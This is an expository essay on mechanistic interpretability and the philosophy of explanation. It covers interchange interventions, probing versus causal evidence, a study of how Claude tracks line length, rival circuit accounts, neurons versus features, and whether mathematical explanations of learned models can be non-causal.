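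An output of 12 would rule out several alternatives, but not all of them. Each digit in the second input is exactly 3 more than the matching digit in the first, so replacing any sum of two digits raises the output by 6. Another swap, with values from (4, 6, 9), separates the possibilities:

| What the neurons hold | Output with values from (4, 5, 6) | Output with values from (4, 6, 9) |
|---|---|---|
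| a + b | 12 | 13 |
| b + c | 12 | 16 |
| a + c | 12 | 15 |
| a only | 9 | 9 |
| a + b + c | 15 | 19 |
| Nothing the network uses | 6 | 6 |

The general definition requires such predictions to hold for every swap. Call the first input x and the second s, and let Z be the neurons that are supposed to hold S. Then the small model H is a causal abstraction of the network N if, for every x and s,

N(x, with Z set to its value on s) = H(x, with S set to its value on s).

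If the small model has several intermediate variables, this must hold for interventions on each of them and on any combination of them. When it does, we can use the small model to work out what those interventions would do to the large one. This gives a precise meaning to the idea that a network with millions of activations "adds a and b first".

Real networks rarely match a small model perfectly, so researchers report interchange intervention accuracy:

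accuracy = number of swaps in which the two outputs agree ÷ number of swaps tried

Three digits from 0 to 9 give 1,000 inputs, and so a million ordered pairs to swap between. If the neurons hold a + b, and the rest of the network uses it as the account requires, the accuracy is 100%. Neurons that do nothing would still score 6.7%, because a + b is the same for both inputs in that share of pairs. Neurons that hold b + c would also score 6.7%, even though they pass the swap from (4, 5, 6).

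A middling score is harder to interpret. An accuracy of 90% could mean that the errors are scattered at random, or that the network uses another method for one kind of input, such as sums above 20. The result also depends on which activations researchers test. A quantity may be spread over many neurons that each do other things too, so researchers can use a method called distributed alignment search to look for a combination of activations that behaves like S. Even when a small model gets a perfect score, a different one might do equally well.

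### Three grades of evidence

The computer scientist Judea Pearl divided causal questions into three ascending grades: association, intervention and counterfactual. Evidence that answers a question of one grade does not by itself answer one of a higher grade. *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) uses these grades to sort claims about the internals of language models.

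In one of their examples, researchers give a language model texts that people have labelled positive or negative, and record the activations in its twelfth layer. They then train a probe, a simple classifier, to predict the labels from the activations. If the probe correctly labels 92% of new texts, that is evidence of an association between the activations and the labels. It justifies the claim that sentiment can be decoded from layer 12, but not the claim that the model represents sentiment there or uses it for anything.

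To reach the second grade, researchers have to change something. They might give the model a film review, ask whether to recommend the film, and overwrite the activations that the probe relies on with values from reviews of the opposite sentiment. If the recommendations tend to flip, those activations affect the recommendations, at least for reviews like the ones tested. They may not be the only route by which sentiment affects the answer, since the model might have another that could do so if this one were missing.

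Questions of the third grade are about a particular case. Given this review, the model advised against the film. Would it have recommended the film if its activations had been different? Pearl answers such questions in three steps: infer the background conditions from what happened, make the change, and work out the result with those conditions held fixed. Joshi and colleagues say that the usual experiments on activations perform only the second step, so most counterfactual claims about language models rest on weaker evidence.

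This seems too strict for claims about individual activations. The input to a network, its weights and any random numbers it used are all on record, so researchers can repeat the same run with one activation changed, whereas a doctor can't restore a patient to his exact earlier state and withhold the drug. The problem comes back when the claim is about sentiment. If most of the positive reviews in an experiment are of comedies, the overwritten activations may carry both sentiment and genre. Repeating the run would then show only the effect of changing both. To separate them, researchers would need reviews in which sentiment and genre vary independently.

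Joshi and colleagues also examined 186 claims in 50 papers about how models work internally. For roughly half, the wording could suggest a higher grade of claim than the evidence supported. But they had assigned grades to common verbs such as "encodes", and they acknowledge that some authors may have been following the field's conventions. The result is therefore better evidence of ambiguous language than of mistaken findings.

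### Information that a network never uses

The idle neuron C illustrates the difference between the first two grades. A probe that reads C can predict with 100% accuracy whether both inputs are on, but the network never uses C.

Something similar could happen with sentiment. To predict the next word, a language model has to keep information about earlier words, including words like "dreadful". A probe could learn to infer a film review's sentiment from this information even if the model itself never does. Millière and Buckner compare probing to throwing large letters into a pond. Someone with good enough equipment might be able to work out the word from the ripples, but this would not show that the pond represents the word.

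Probes have misled researchers. Simple probes can identify words' parts of speech with over 97% accuracy from the activations of BERT, an early Google language model. As Joshi and colleagues recount, John Hewitt and Percy Liang found that probes could also learn labels assigned to words at random, so some of a probe's success may come from its own training. Yanai Elazar and colleagues then removed various properties from a model's activations and measured how much worse the model became at its task. They found no correlation between how accurately a probe could read a property and how much the model depended on that property.

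According to the philosophical theories that Millière and Buckner draw on, an activation pattern represents something only if it carries information about that thing, influences behaviour in a way relevant to the task, and can be wrong. A probe provides evidence only for the first condition. An intervention can provide evidence for the other two, for instance if activations taken from a positive review make the model treat a negative one as positive.

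### How a language model tracks the length of a line

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025), one of the most detailed causal studies of a large language model, investigates how Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's models, predicts where a line of text will end. Many documents, such as old emails and court rulings, have lines of limited width, so a model that predicts such text has to predict the line breaks too. The model receives the text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words represented by numbers, with no indication of how many characters each contains.

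They replaced the line breaks in ordinary prose so that no line exceeded a chosen width, from 15 to 150 characters. By the third line, the model usually predicted the breaks correctly. In their main example, the limit was 50 characters, the current line had reached 42, and the next word was "aluminum", which needs ten characters with the space before it and the full stop after it. The model correctly predicted a line break.

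The researchers hypothesized that the model estimates the number of characters so far, compares it with the width of earlier lines to get the number remaining, and compares that with the length of the word it predicts next. A probe on activations early in the network supported the first step, accounting for 98.5% of the variation in the character count. When the researchers averaged the activations for each count from 1 to 150, the averages lay along a twisting curve, and six dimensions captured 95% of their variation.

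This was still only an association, so they intervened in two ways. First, they erased the dimensions that carried the count, and as a control they erased an equal number of random dimensions. Erasing the count had a large effect on the model's predictions only where the next token was a line break. We would expect this if the model used these dimensions to decide when to end a line and for little else.

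The other intervention was more precise. At the end of the "aluminum" example, they subtracted the average activations for a count of 42 and added the average for some other count c:

new activations = old activations − average for 42 + average for c

They did this for the last two tokens in three neighbouring layers, setting the count for the earlier token six lower to keep the two consistent. If the hypothesis is right, the model should write "aluminum" once the altered count is low enough for ten more characters to fit, even though the text has not changed. Altering the six dimensions was enough to change whether the model broke the line. A similar experiment on the estimate of characters remaining, which needs only two dimensions, also worked.

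They could also explain how the model compares the count with the width. The comparison depends on attention heads, which bring information from earlier in the text to the current position. Some heads in effect rotate the curve of counts so that each count lines up with a slightly larger width. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) report in an archival version of the study that this raises the best match between counts and widths from about 0.25 to almost 1, where 1 is perfect alignment. Such a head therefore responds strongly when the line is nearly full. One head alone would respond in much the same way with 5 characters left as with 17, but the model removes this ambiguity by combining several heads with different offsets.

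Near the end of the network, the number of characters remaining and the length of the next word vary in almost perpendicular directions, so a flat boundary can separate cases where the word fits from cases where it does not. The researchers tested such a boundary on real text. Given one place where a line break belonged and one where it did not, the boundary would rank them correctly 91% of the time.

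The most striking test used the account to find an input that would disrupt the model's prediction. The researchers noticed that in records of changes to computer code, which use "@@" as a separator, some of the heads that normally attend to the previous line break attend to "@@" instead. When they inserted "@@" into the "aluminum" example without changing the length of the line, the heads attended to it, and the model became much less likely to predict the break. Without any insertion, the model gave the line break a probability of 0.79. The researchers then tried 180 pairs of characters. Most reduced this probability only moderately, but a few, mainly ones used in code, reduced it sharply. The pairs that drew the most attention away from the previous line break also tended to reduce the probability most.

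In Woodward's terms, the rule "the model breaks the line when the next word will not fit" is invariant under changes to the width and the words, but not under the insertion of "@@". The account of the heads explains why the rule fails there.

The researchers tested the erasure on a whole dataset but altered the count in detail for only one example. They did not work out how the model determines the line width when earlier lines differ in length, or how it handles words made of several tokens. T-Tech's follow-up, *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs*, found that openly available models also have internal features that track position in a line, which suggests that such features are not unique to Claude.

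Gurnee and colleagues first used only probes and interventions, and made little progress because they were looking for the wrong quantities, such as a mixture of the current position and the line width, which the model does not represent cleanly. They found the right ones only after using a method that breaks activations into a large set of features without anyone specifying those features in advance. Interventions can test whether a model uses a quantity only once someone has thought of that quantity.

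### Does interpretation have to be causal?

Millière and Buckner argue for interventions because good behaviour proves little about how a model produces it. A student who scores well on an exam may have found the answer key online, and a language model may likewise have memorized test questions that were in its training data. They also warn against what they call the re-description fallacy, the mistake of thinking that describing a model as "next-token prediction" or "matrix multiplication" settles how it achieves what it does. Both descriptions are true whether the model has memorized its answers or worked them out.

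The same problem arises with line breaks. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) measures how well a model predicts them by the distance, in characters, between the predicted break and the correct one. This is a good test of whether a model can do the task. But a model that counted tokens and multiplied by the average token length might do fairly well on ordinary prose, and its score would not reveal the shortcut.

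Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, build causes into the definition of the field. They define mechanistic interpretability as the search for explanations of neural networks that have four properties:

- Model-level: they explain the network itself, not a larger product that combines it with search tools or other programs.
- Ontic: they refer to things that are really in the network, not to convenient fictions.
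- Causal-mechanistic: they trace a continuous chain of causes from input to output.
- Falsifiable: evidence could show them to be wrong.

They contrast causal-mechanistic explanations with three other kinds. In the line-length example, a statistical explanation might be that line breaks are more likely after long lines. A telic explanation, which cites a purpose, might be that the model breaks lines to predict its text correctly. A nomological explanation would cite a general law, perhaps that every large model trained on fixed-width text learns to reproduce that width. All three could be true, but none would have led anyone to try "@@".

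Ayonrinde and Jaburi also distinguish behavioural from explanatory faithfulness. An explanation is behaviourally faithful to a model if it gives the same outputs, and explanatorily faithful if its intermediate steps match the model's activations, layer by layer. "Add b and c, then add a" is behaviourally but not explanatorily faithful to a network that adds a and b first.

The case for causal accounts, then, is that people who rely on a model want to know what it will do in untested situations and what will happen if someone modifies it. Two mechanisms can produce the same results on every test and still differ in exactly those situations. We therefore have to know which mechanism the model has, and since we often cannot find that out by observation alone, we have to intervene.

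This is a convincing argument against relying on probes and test scores, but it leaves room for behavioural experiments, because changing one word of a prompt and comparing the answers is also an intervention. The "@@" experiment was one example, though the researchers would have had little reason to choose those characters from the thousands of possible pairs if they hadn't studied the heads.

The argument also does not establish that every question about a model needs a causal answer. Ayonrinde and Jaburi are defining one research programme, and they accept that other kinds of interpretability are useful. The success of their programme depends on what they call the Principle of Explanatory Optimism, the conjecture that people can understand the algorithms learned by networks that do well on new data. Woodward assumed in 1997 that all explanation is causal "in a suitably broad sense", but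 the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* notes that a defender of his kind of theory need not deny that non-causal explanations exist.

The line-length study may contain a non-causal explanation. The curve that represents the character count has ripples in it, which Gurnee and colleagues explain as the best way to fit many points into a few dimensions while keeping neighbours close together and other points apart. Without using a language model, they simulated 100 points on a six-dimensional sphere, with each point attracting its nearest neighbours and repelling the rest, and similar ripples appeared. Training presumably caused Claude's activations to take this shape, but geometry seems to explain why the shape is a good one.

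## What follows when several causal accounts fit the same model?

Statisticians call a model identifiable if the data could determine a single set of values for its parameters. By analogy, the explanation of a network's behaviour is identifiable if only one account passes the tests researchers have agreed on. More than one account can correctly predict the result of every interchange intervention.

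Take a network with three inputs, a, b and c, each 0 or 1, whose output is 1 when an odd number of them are on. It has three middle units. P is 1 when exactly one of a and b is on, Q is 1 when exactly one of b and c is on, and R copies b. The output is 1 when an odd number of P, Q and R are on. Here are two accounts of how it works:

- It compares a with b, stores the result in P, and then combines the result with c.
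- It compares b with c, stores the result in Q, and then combines the result with a.

To test them, we can run the network on 1, 0, 0 and swap in values from a run on 0, 0, 1.

| Run on 1, 0, 0 | P | Q | R | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| P taken from 0, 0, 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Q taken from 0, 0, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

On the first account, the swapped P (0) combines with c (0) to give the correct output, 0. On the second, the swapped Q (1) combines with a (1) to give 0 as well. Q indicates whether c differs from b, and R gives b, so Q and R together determine c. Whatever value we put into P, the output depends on that value and on c. P and R determine a in the same way, so each account gets all 64 possible swaps right.

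### Counting the accounts that fit

To find out how common such rivals are, Méloux, Portet and colleagues trained networks small enough to search exhaustively (*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, 2025). Their main example is a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each that detects whether exactly one of two inputs is on.

They searched it in two ways. In the first, they ran every possible circuit on its own and found 85 that always gave the right answer. They then tried to read each neuron in these circuits as a logic gate by dividing its activations into low and high ranges. For example, a neuron whose activation is 0, 1 or 2 when zero, one or two inputs are active could be read as an OR gate if the cut falls between 0 and 1, or as an AND gate if it falls between 1 and 2. A reading passed if the gates fitted together from input to output. The 85 circuits had 45,543 passing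 readings in total, an average of about 536 per circuit.

In the second search, they started with two candidate algorithms and looked for groups of neurons that responded to swaps as one of them predicted. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

The larger number is less worrying than it looks because that search involved no swaps, and a circuit could pass even if it contained unnecessary neurons. The 159 matches are better evidence because they passed tests that used interventions, though many could be the same algorithm placed in different neurons.

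As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of passing accounts rose from 38 to 910,000 in the first kind of search and from 8 to 3,700 in the second. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect match, and none had exactly one reading of a circuit. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 working circuits.

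These are still tiny networks. Training one on several logic gates at once reduced the number of accounts that fit it, presumably because less of the network was idle. A language model has to fit thousands of tasks into its neurons, so it might also have fewer accounts. But the decline levelled off after four gates. Méloux and colleagues accept that large models may be different, but say that someone would have to show why.

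### Maps that do the algorithm's work

When a quantity is spread over many neurons, researchers use a reversible function called an alignment map to turn a layer's activations into new variables. They then swap the value of one variable and convert the result back into activations. Distributed alignment search allows only linear maps, which in effect rotate the activations, but the definition of causal abstraction also allows nonlinear ones.

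Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without some such limit, almost any algorithm that solves a task fits almost any network that solves it. Roughly, if every input produces a different pattern of activations, a complicated enough map can identify the input from the pattern and compute whatever intermediate value the algorithm requires. After a swap, the map can convert back to a pattern that happens to make the network give the output the algorithm predicts. The match is then a result of the computation done by the map.

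The proof has five assumptions:

- The possible inputs can be listed, as strings of text can.
- No layer loses any information about the input.
- At every layer, some pattern of activations would produce each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to match the steps of the algorithm.
- The network solves the task.

The second holds almost surely for untrained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, if one ignores rounding. The third can fail in theory, though in practice language models seem able to produce all their outputs.

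The theorem guarantees only that a suitable map exists, so Sutter and colleagues also tried to train one. In their task, a language model reads a sentence in which one person gives something to another and has to name the recipient. They looked for an algorithm that checks the order of the names and then picks one. With a flexible non-linear map, the algorithm matched untrained models on 100% of swaps, although these models could not do the task at all. One model with 410 million parameters began to learn the task only after about 3,000 training steps, but with the most complex map they tried, the algorithm matched it nearly perfectly from the start. On a simpler task with yes-or-no answers, the match with untrained networks was over 80%.

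Attempts failed for one algorithm in the simpler task, where scores stayed near 50% with every type of map. Sutter and colleagues attribute this to a map that was still too weak. More importantly, scores were low when they tested the recipient task on names that were not in the training examples. The map had learned facts about particular names, whereas an account of how the model picks the recipient ought to hold for any name. Linear maps gave more plausible results, with scores that rose roughly as the model learned the task. Even so, their scores sometimes exceeded the model's own accuracy, which suggests that a linear map can also perform part of the task itself.

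### The subspace illusion

Two years earlier, *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) had described one way linear swaps can mislead. In its toy example, a network copies a number. Neurons H1 and H3 both hold the input, and H2 is always 0. The output is 2 × H2 + H3, so H1 has no effect on it.

Suppose a researcher suspects that the sum of H1 and H2 carries the input. With an input of 1, that sum is 1. To swap in the value from a run with an input of 5, the researcher adds 2 to each neuron, which raises the sum to 5. H1 becomes 3, H2 becomes 2, and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. This is the expected output, but H1 is disconnected from the output and H2 never changes in an ordinary run, so the intervention works through a route that the network does not use. Makelov and colleagues called this an interpretability illusion and reported examples in GPT-2, an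 early OpenAI language model. They also described a direction that the model does seem to use, which they confirmed with further experiments.

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who had developed distributed alignment search, objected to the word "illusion". To detect an illusion, Makelov and colleagues remove the part of a direction that cannot affect the output and check whether most of the swap's effect disappears. Wu and colleagues applied this test to H3 alone, which does carry the signal. Swapping 5 for 1 then gave an output of 1.8 instead of 5, so the test wrongly classed H3 as an illusion. They also pointed out that in one GPT-2 experiment, at most 4.2% of swaps in the suspect layers produced the predicted name, which they would count as finding nothing.

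They are right about the test, but their criticism does not undermine the toy example. Changing the sum of H1 and H2 changes the output, but the output does not depend on this sum in ordinary runs. A further intervention can separate the two claims. If we hold H2 at 0 during the swap, the output stays at 1, whereas holding H2 at 0 in an ordinary run does not change the output.

### Neurons or features?

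Researchers also disagree about which parts of a model an account should mention. Early studies found neurons that responded to unrelated things, including one in an image classifier that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons stores unrelated concepts in the same neurons. Many researchers therefore turned to the sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to rewrite the first one's activations as combinations of a long list of features, only a few of which are active at a time.

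In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that this detour was mostly unnecessary. He counts a neuron's positive and negative activations separately and calls each a pole. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open language model, he and his colleagues estimated that roughly 90% of poles have one main job and about 7% have two related jobs. They did not yet understand the remaining 2–4%. In 2023, a project he started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable in an older model.

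Cammarata warns against relying on the exact figures, and he included a number mainly because early readers wanted one. The figures depend on the threshold for ignoring weak activations, and on whether, for example, similar idioms in two languages count as one thing. The tools also introduce errors. The software looked only at earlier text, so a neuron for the *Titanic* seemed to have unrelated functions when it was often detecting that the next word was "boat".

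In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) at Anthropic looked at both what activates a neuron and what it contributes to the output. One neuron in a Llama model is active for a question about a password-cracking tool and for one about the author of the fourth Gospel. The tool is called John the Ripper, and the neuron has the same effect in both cases, making "John" more likely. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. This figure is a share of cases, not neurons, so it does not directly confirm Cammarata's 90%.

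In Goodfire's technical study *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) concede that some neurons have unrelated jobs. They also found that switching off the weakest 92.2% of expert-neuron activations in one model raised its prediction error by only 2.9%. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, the pseudonymous inneratom-ai (2026) repeated this kind of test on 23 open models, allowing the same rise in error. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed for each token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Even if people can understand nearly every neuron, an account that mentions 286,000 of them is too long to be useful.

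Other researchers still start from features. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) treat it as established that a neuron contributes to several features, depending on the context.

Experiments may not settle this dispute. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that accounts based on neurons can be as sparse as those based on sparse-autoencoder features. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) reports that adjusting a model through its neurons changes its behaviour about as well as trained methods do. If both kinds of account are compact and support successful interventions, a preference for one has to rest on something else. One advantage of neurons is that they are already in the network, whereas obtaining the features requires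 training a second network.

### What can choose between them?

When several causal accounts still fit the results of interventions, scientists can prefer the one that is simplest, covers the most cases or best unifies the facts. None of these criteria is about causes, which seems to be a problem for the view that understanding means knowing what makes a difference to what.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, take up this problem because it has already occurred in practice: two research groups had proposed inconsistent mechanisms for the same model, and both seemed valid. They collect what they call explanatory virtues, properties that make an account more likely to be true. They draw these from Bayesian statistics, Thomas Kuhn, the physicist David Deutsch and Hempel's theory of laws. An account must first be causal and falsifiable. To choose among those that are,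 they consider three virtues most important:

- Simplicity, which they measure by the number of entities in the account, the length of its description, or the length of the shortest program that generates it.
- Fruitfulness, the probability that the account gives to data that nobody had when they devised it.
- Being hard to vary. An account is hard to vary if no small edit would improve its score, where the score is log P(data | account) − complexity.

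They also define a virtue they call co-explanation, which measures how well an account ties observations together:

co-explanation = log P(all the data | account) − sum of log P(each observation | account)

Suppose that, on one account, a single circuit serves two tasks, so a damaged model is equally likely to fail both or neither. The probability of failing both is ½. Each failure also has a probability of ½ on its own, so if the two were independent, the probability of both would be ¼. The co-explanation is therefore log₂(½ ÷ ¼) = 1 bit. An account with a separate circuit for each task, and independent chances of failure, would score 0. Their measure of unification is the expected value of co-explanation over possible data. Some philosophers have based a whole theory of explanation on unification.

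These virtues rightly count against the accounts of the untrained language models, since an account that needs an elaborate map to fit is far from simple, and one that fails on new names is not fruitful. They help less when the rival accounts are more alike. Ayonrinde and Jaburi acknowledge that different measures of simplicity can rank accounts differently. Méloux and colleagues found that simplicity did not single out one account in their networks, and they ask why anyone should reject a completely different account because it has one extra node. The virtues cannot help at all with the network with units P, Q and R, because its two accounts are identical except that a and c are exchanged, so they are equally simple, accurate and hard to vary.

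A defender of causal accounts can accept all of these virtues. A detective who prefers a theory with one burglar to a theory with three uses simplicity as evidence about who caused the break-in, and the explanation is still causal. Ayonrinde and Jaburi likewise treat the virtues as signs of truth. Fruitfulness even includes success in predicting new interventions. The need for such criteria therefore shows that the results of interventions are not always enough to find the right causal account, but not that understanding consists of simplicity or unity.

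This defence works only if there is a causal fact that the virtues could be evidence for. If two accounts agree about every possible intervention, simplicity cannot be evidence that only one of them is right about the causes. Someone who still understands the network better through the simpler account has gained something other than causal information.

### Narrowing the field, or accepting it

Restricting the alignment maps can reduce the number of rival accounts. Linear maps rule out most spurious matches, but using only these maps assumes that networks store information linearly, and there is strong evidence that some concepts are stored in other ways. Sutter and colleagues call this a dilemma because researchers may miss something the network does if the map is too strict, or find something it does not do if the map is too permissive. They recommend deciding case by case, and using linear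 maps where there is independent reason to expect linear storage.

A less arbitrary restriction is that a map must also work on inputs unlike those used to find it. The study of line lengths in Claude did something similar. The researchers altered the character count by simple addition and subtraction, and their account led them to a new way of disrupting the model.

More interventions would help too. Many of the rivals leave some neurons out, and Méloux and colleagues suggest requiring an account to cover every state of the network or show that the parts it leaves out make no difference. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) propose that researchers treat an explanation as a statistical estimate, report its uncertainty, and test it against specific alternatives. This would catch accounts that fit untrained networks as well as trained ones, but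 researchers can test only the alternatives that someone has thought of.

It may also be reasonable to accept several accounts. Physicists can describe the same motion with Lagrange's equations or Hamilton's, which use different quantities but give the same predictions. An engineer who wants to predict or control a model may not care which of two equally successful accounts to use. That indifference is risky if the accounts give different predictions for cases nobody has tested.

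We can safely accept both accounts of the network with P, Q and R because both follow from a fuller description, that the output is 1 when an odd number of the three units are on. This description covers every intervention on those units. The accounts seemed to conflict only because a different pair of inputs came first in each. We can tell without experimenting on the network that both orders must give the same answer, since whether a total is odd does not depend on the order of addition.

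## Can a model be explained by mathematics instead of causes?

Some philosophers think that mathematical facts, like the one about odd totals, can explain physical events without describing causes.

The standard example of a mathematical explanation comes from Lange (2013), in *What Makes a Scientific Explanation Distinctively Mathematical?* A mother has 23 strawberries and three children. She fails whenever she tries to share them equally without cutting any, because 23 is not divisible by 3.

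On Lange's view, a mathematical explanation shows that the outcome follows from a framework that any possible causes would have to fit. Philosophers call this explanation by constraint. The laws about particular forces could have been different (gravity might have weakened with the cube of distance), but no change to those laws would let the mother succeed. Her failure is therefore more strongly necessary than an outcome that depends on those laws. An explanation of this kind can still mention causes, and an explanation that uses mathematics doesn't always qualify. Physicists need an integral to derive the electric field around a charged wire, but Lange counts that explanation as ordinary because the integral only adds up the contributions of the charges.

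One fact can have both kinds of explanation. Hang a pendulum from the weight of another pendulum and let both swing in the same plane. There are four positions in which the pair will stay at rest, since each pendulum can point straight down or straight up. If the weights have masses m and M, the pendulums have lengths L and K, and α and β are their angles from the vertical, the potential energy is

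U = −mgL cos α − Mg(L cos α + K cos β)

The forces balance where a small change in either angle does not change the potential energy U to first order, which happens only when sin α = sin β = 0. This explanation is causal because it describes how gravity acts on the weights.

The other explanation ignores gravity. Each angle comes back to its starting value after a full turn, so every position of the pair corresponds to a point on the surface of a doughnut. We can treat the energy at each point as a height. It is a theorem that on such a surface the number of valleys, minus the number of passes, plus the number of peaks, is zero (leaving aside some degenerate surfaces). There must be at least one valley and one peak, so there are at least two passes, which makes at least four level points. The same argument applies if the weights are lopsided or springs are added. It explains why two very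 different double pendulums both have at least four resting positions, which would look like a coincidence if we calculated the forces on each one separately.

### Moving the causes into the question

Some North American cicadas have life cycles of 13 or 17 years, both prime numbers. One explanation is that a prime cycle rarely coincides with the cycles of predators. *How Mathematics Can Make a Difference* (Baron, Colyvan and Ripley, 2017) points out that a 14-year cicada can meet predators with cycles of 1, 2, 7 and 14 years, but a 13-year cicada meets only those with cycles of 1 and 13. Lange classes this explanation as causal because it relies on natural selection. In his view, mathematics alone explains only the narrower fact that cicadas with prime cycles meet periodic predators less often.

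Jha, Campbell and colleagues (2024), in *Are Mathematical Explanations Causal Explanations in Disguise?*, object to this narrowing. If we ask why bees build hexagonal honeycombs, the answer includes the causal fact that bees benefited from saving wax. The theorem that hexagons divide a flat surface into equal areas with the least total length of wall is enough to explain why bees that use as little wax as possible build hexagonal honeycombs, but only because we have moved the causal fact into the question. Jha and colleagues conclude that either every application of mathematics can be made to count as a mathematical explanation, or these explanations are causal ones in disguise. Lange (2025), in *Defending "Distinctively Mathematical" Scientific Explanations*, denies both that he manipulates the questions and that his view makes such explanations too common to matter.

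Jha and colleagues are right that a small change of wording can turn one kind of explanation into the other. Still, the two questions about bees are different, and someone could know the answer to one and not the other.

We can reword the question in the same way for any output of any neural network. If we ask why the network that detects whether exactly one input is on gave 0 for the inputs 1, 1, part of the answer is that someone chose its weights. But if we ask why a network with *these* weights gives 0 for 1, 1, the answer is arithmetic and could not have been different. A language model's answers follow just as necessarily from its weights, its input and any random numbers it uses, yet people still don't understand them. So showing that an output was mathematically necessary is not enough to understand it.

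### What if there were 24 strawberries?

Jansson and Saatsi (2019), in *Explanatory Abstractions*, reach a similar conclusion about the strawberries. Suppose you know that it is mathematically impossible for the mother to succeed with 23, but not what would happen with any other number. They doubt that you would have an explanation. If you then learned that she could succeed with 24, you would have a thin one. The full explanation is better because it also tells you that she could succeed with 21 but not with 22 or 25. The failure with 23 is equally necessary in all three cases, so the improvement must come from the answers to what-if questions.

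This suggests that Woodward's test for explanations could be applied beyond causes. Woodward (2018), in *Some Varieties of Non-Causal Explanation*, considers requiring that an explanation answer what-if questions without requiring that the answers describe interventions. Reutlinger (2015), in *Is There A Monist Theory of Causal and Non-Causal Explanations?*, proposes a single theory in which causal and non-causal explanations both work by revealing how one thing depends on another.

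It is harder to say what would follow if the mathematics were different, for instance if 13 were not prime, than if there were a different number of strawberries. Baron and colleagues answer that we should treat this like any other supposition. We decide which facts to hold fixed, change the one we are interested in, and work out what follows. If we hold too much fixed, we get contradictions. For example, if 5 + 7 were 13 and also still 12, then 12 would equal 13, 0 would equal 1, and all numbers would be identical. We avoid this by no longer assuming that 5 + 7 is 12, just as a man who wonders what would have happened if he had worn his blue jacket does not also suppose that he was wearing the green one. *A Counterfactual Approach to Explanation in Mathematics* (Baron, Colyvan and Ripley, 2020) extends the method to explanations within pure mathematics.

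People who study learned models seldom need such unusual suppositions, because they can ask what a network would do with a different input or weight, and both changes are possible.

### Does a learned model have causes at all?

Buijsman argues that a machine-learning system is itself a mathematical object, so strictly speaking nothing in it causes anything. This is a stronger claim than that some facts about learned models have mathematical explanations. First, textbooks define such a system as a function fitted to data, and researchers study how that function behaves. Second, the system is software, and software is not identical to any machine that runs it. The same program can run on many computers, and if one of them gives a wrong answer because of faulty hardware, we say that the computer went wrong, not the program. Buijsman favours an account of software on which a program is a specification,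 rather like a recipe, that physical machines can carry out.

The obvious reply is that a model has to run on physical hardware. Adrian Erasmus and colleagues described a network that classifies mammograms causally, treating feeding in the image and computing each layer as causal processes, and the signals between layers as causal interactions. Buijsman agrees that causal processes take place in the chip, but he thinks they are not what we want explained when we ask about the model.

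The details of the hardware matter for some questions. If a memory fault makes one hospital's computer report cancer in a healthy patient, the network's specification cannot explain the error, because the network as specified would give a different answer. But if the network makes the same mistake on every computer, the hardware is irrelevant, and Buijsman is right to leave it out.

But an explanation can leave out the hardware and still be causal. The engineers' account of the microprocessor and Strevens's procedure both leave out detail and remain causal. Buijsman's conclusion follows only if we are trying to explain the specification. Someone who wants to know why patients keep getting wrong diagnoses is asking about physical events, and can get a causal answer that doesn't mention electrons.

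If Buijsman is right, little changes in practice. He removes the word "cause" from Woodward's conditions on interventions and finds that changes to a model can still meet them. Overwriting an input or activation replaces whatever would otherwise have set it, and the change can affect the output only through the later steps of the calculation. Researchers can therefore keep swapping activations and testing small models against large ones, and would only have to describe the results as dependence rather than causation.

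The same goes for training. Some face-recognition systems were much less accurate for people with darker skin, and researchers traced this to training data of mostly light-skinned faces. More representative data greatly reduced the gap. Buijsman counts this as explaining why the gap was large rather than much smaller, since it identifies what the gap depended on.

### Which way does the explanation run?

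An account of explanation without causes again faces the problem of the flagpole and its shadow. If a mother has shared her strawberries equally among three children, we can deduce that she did not have 23, but the equal sharing does not explain why she did not have 23. Craver and Povich (2017), in *The Directionality of Distinctively Mathematical Explanations*, argue that Lange's theory cannot account for the direction of explanation in his own examples.

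Jansson and Saatsi answer that the dependence runs only one way. Having 23 strawberries makes it impossible to give three children equal shares, but that impossibility does not determine the number, which could also be 22 or 25. Lange (2021) argues that this answer fails, along with several others that rely on what-if questions. As Buijsman reports his argument, the outcome does determine the number if we describe it more fully. If each child got 7 strawberries and 2 were left over, there must have been 3 × 7 + 2 = 23.

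Buijsman adds that some programs are designed to work backwards from a learned model's output to its input. A rejected loan applicant, for example, may want to know the smallest change to the application that would have led the model to accept it. Given a precise enough measure of the size of a change, such programs can return a single answer. So we can say what the input would have been if the output had been different, even though the output does not explain the input.

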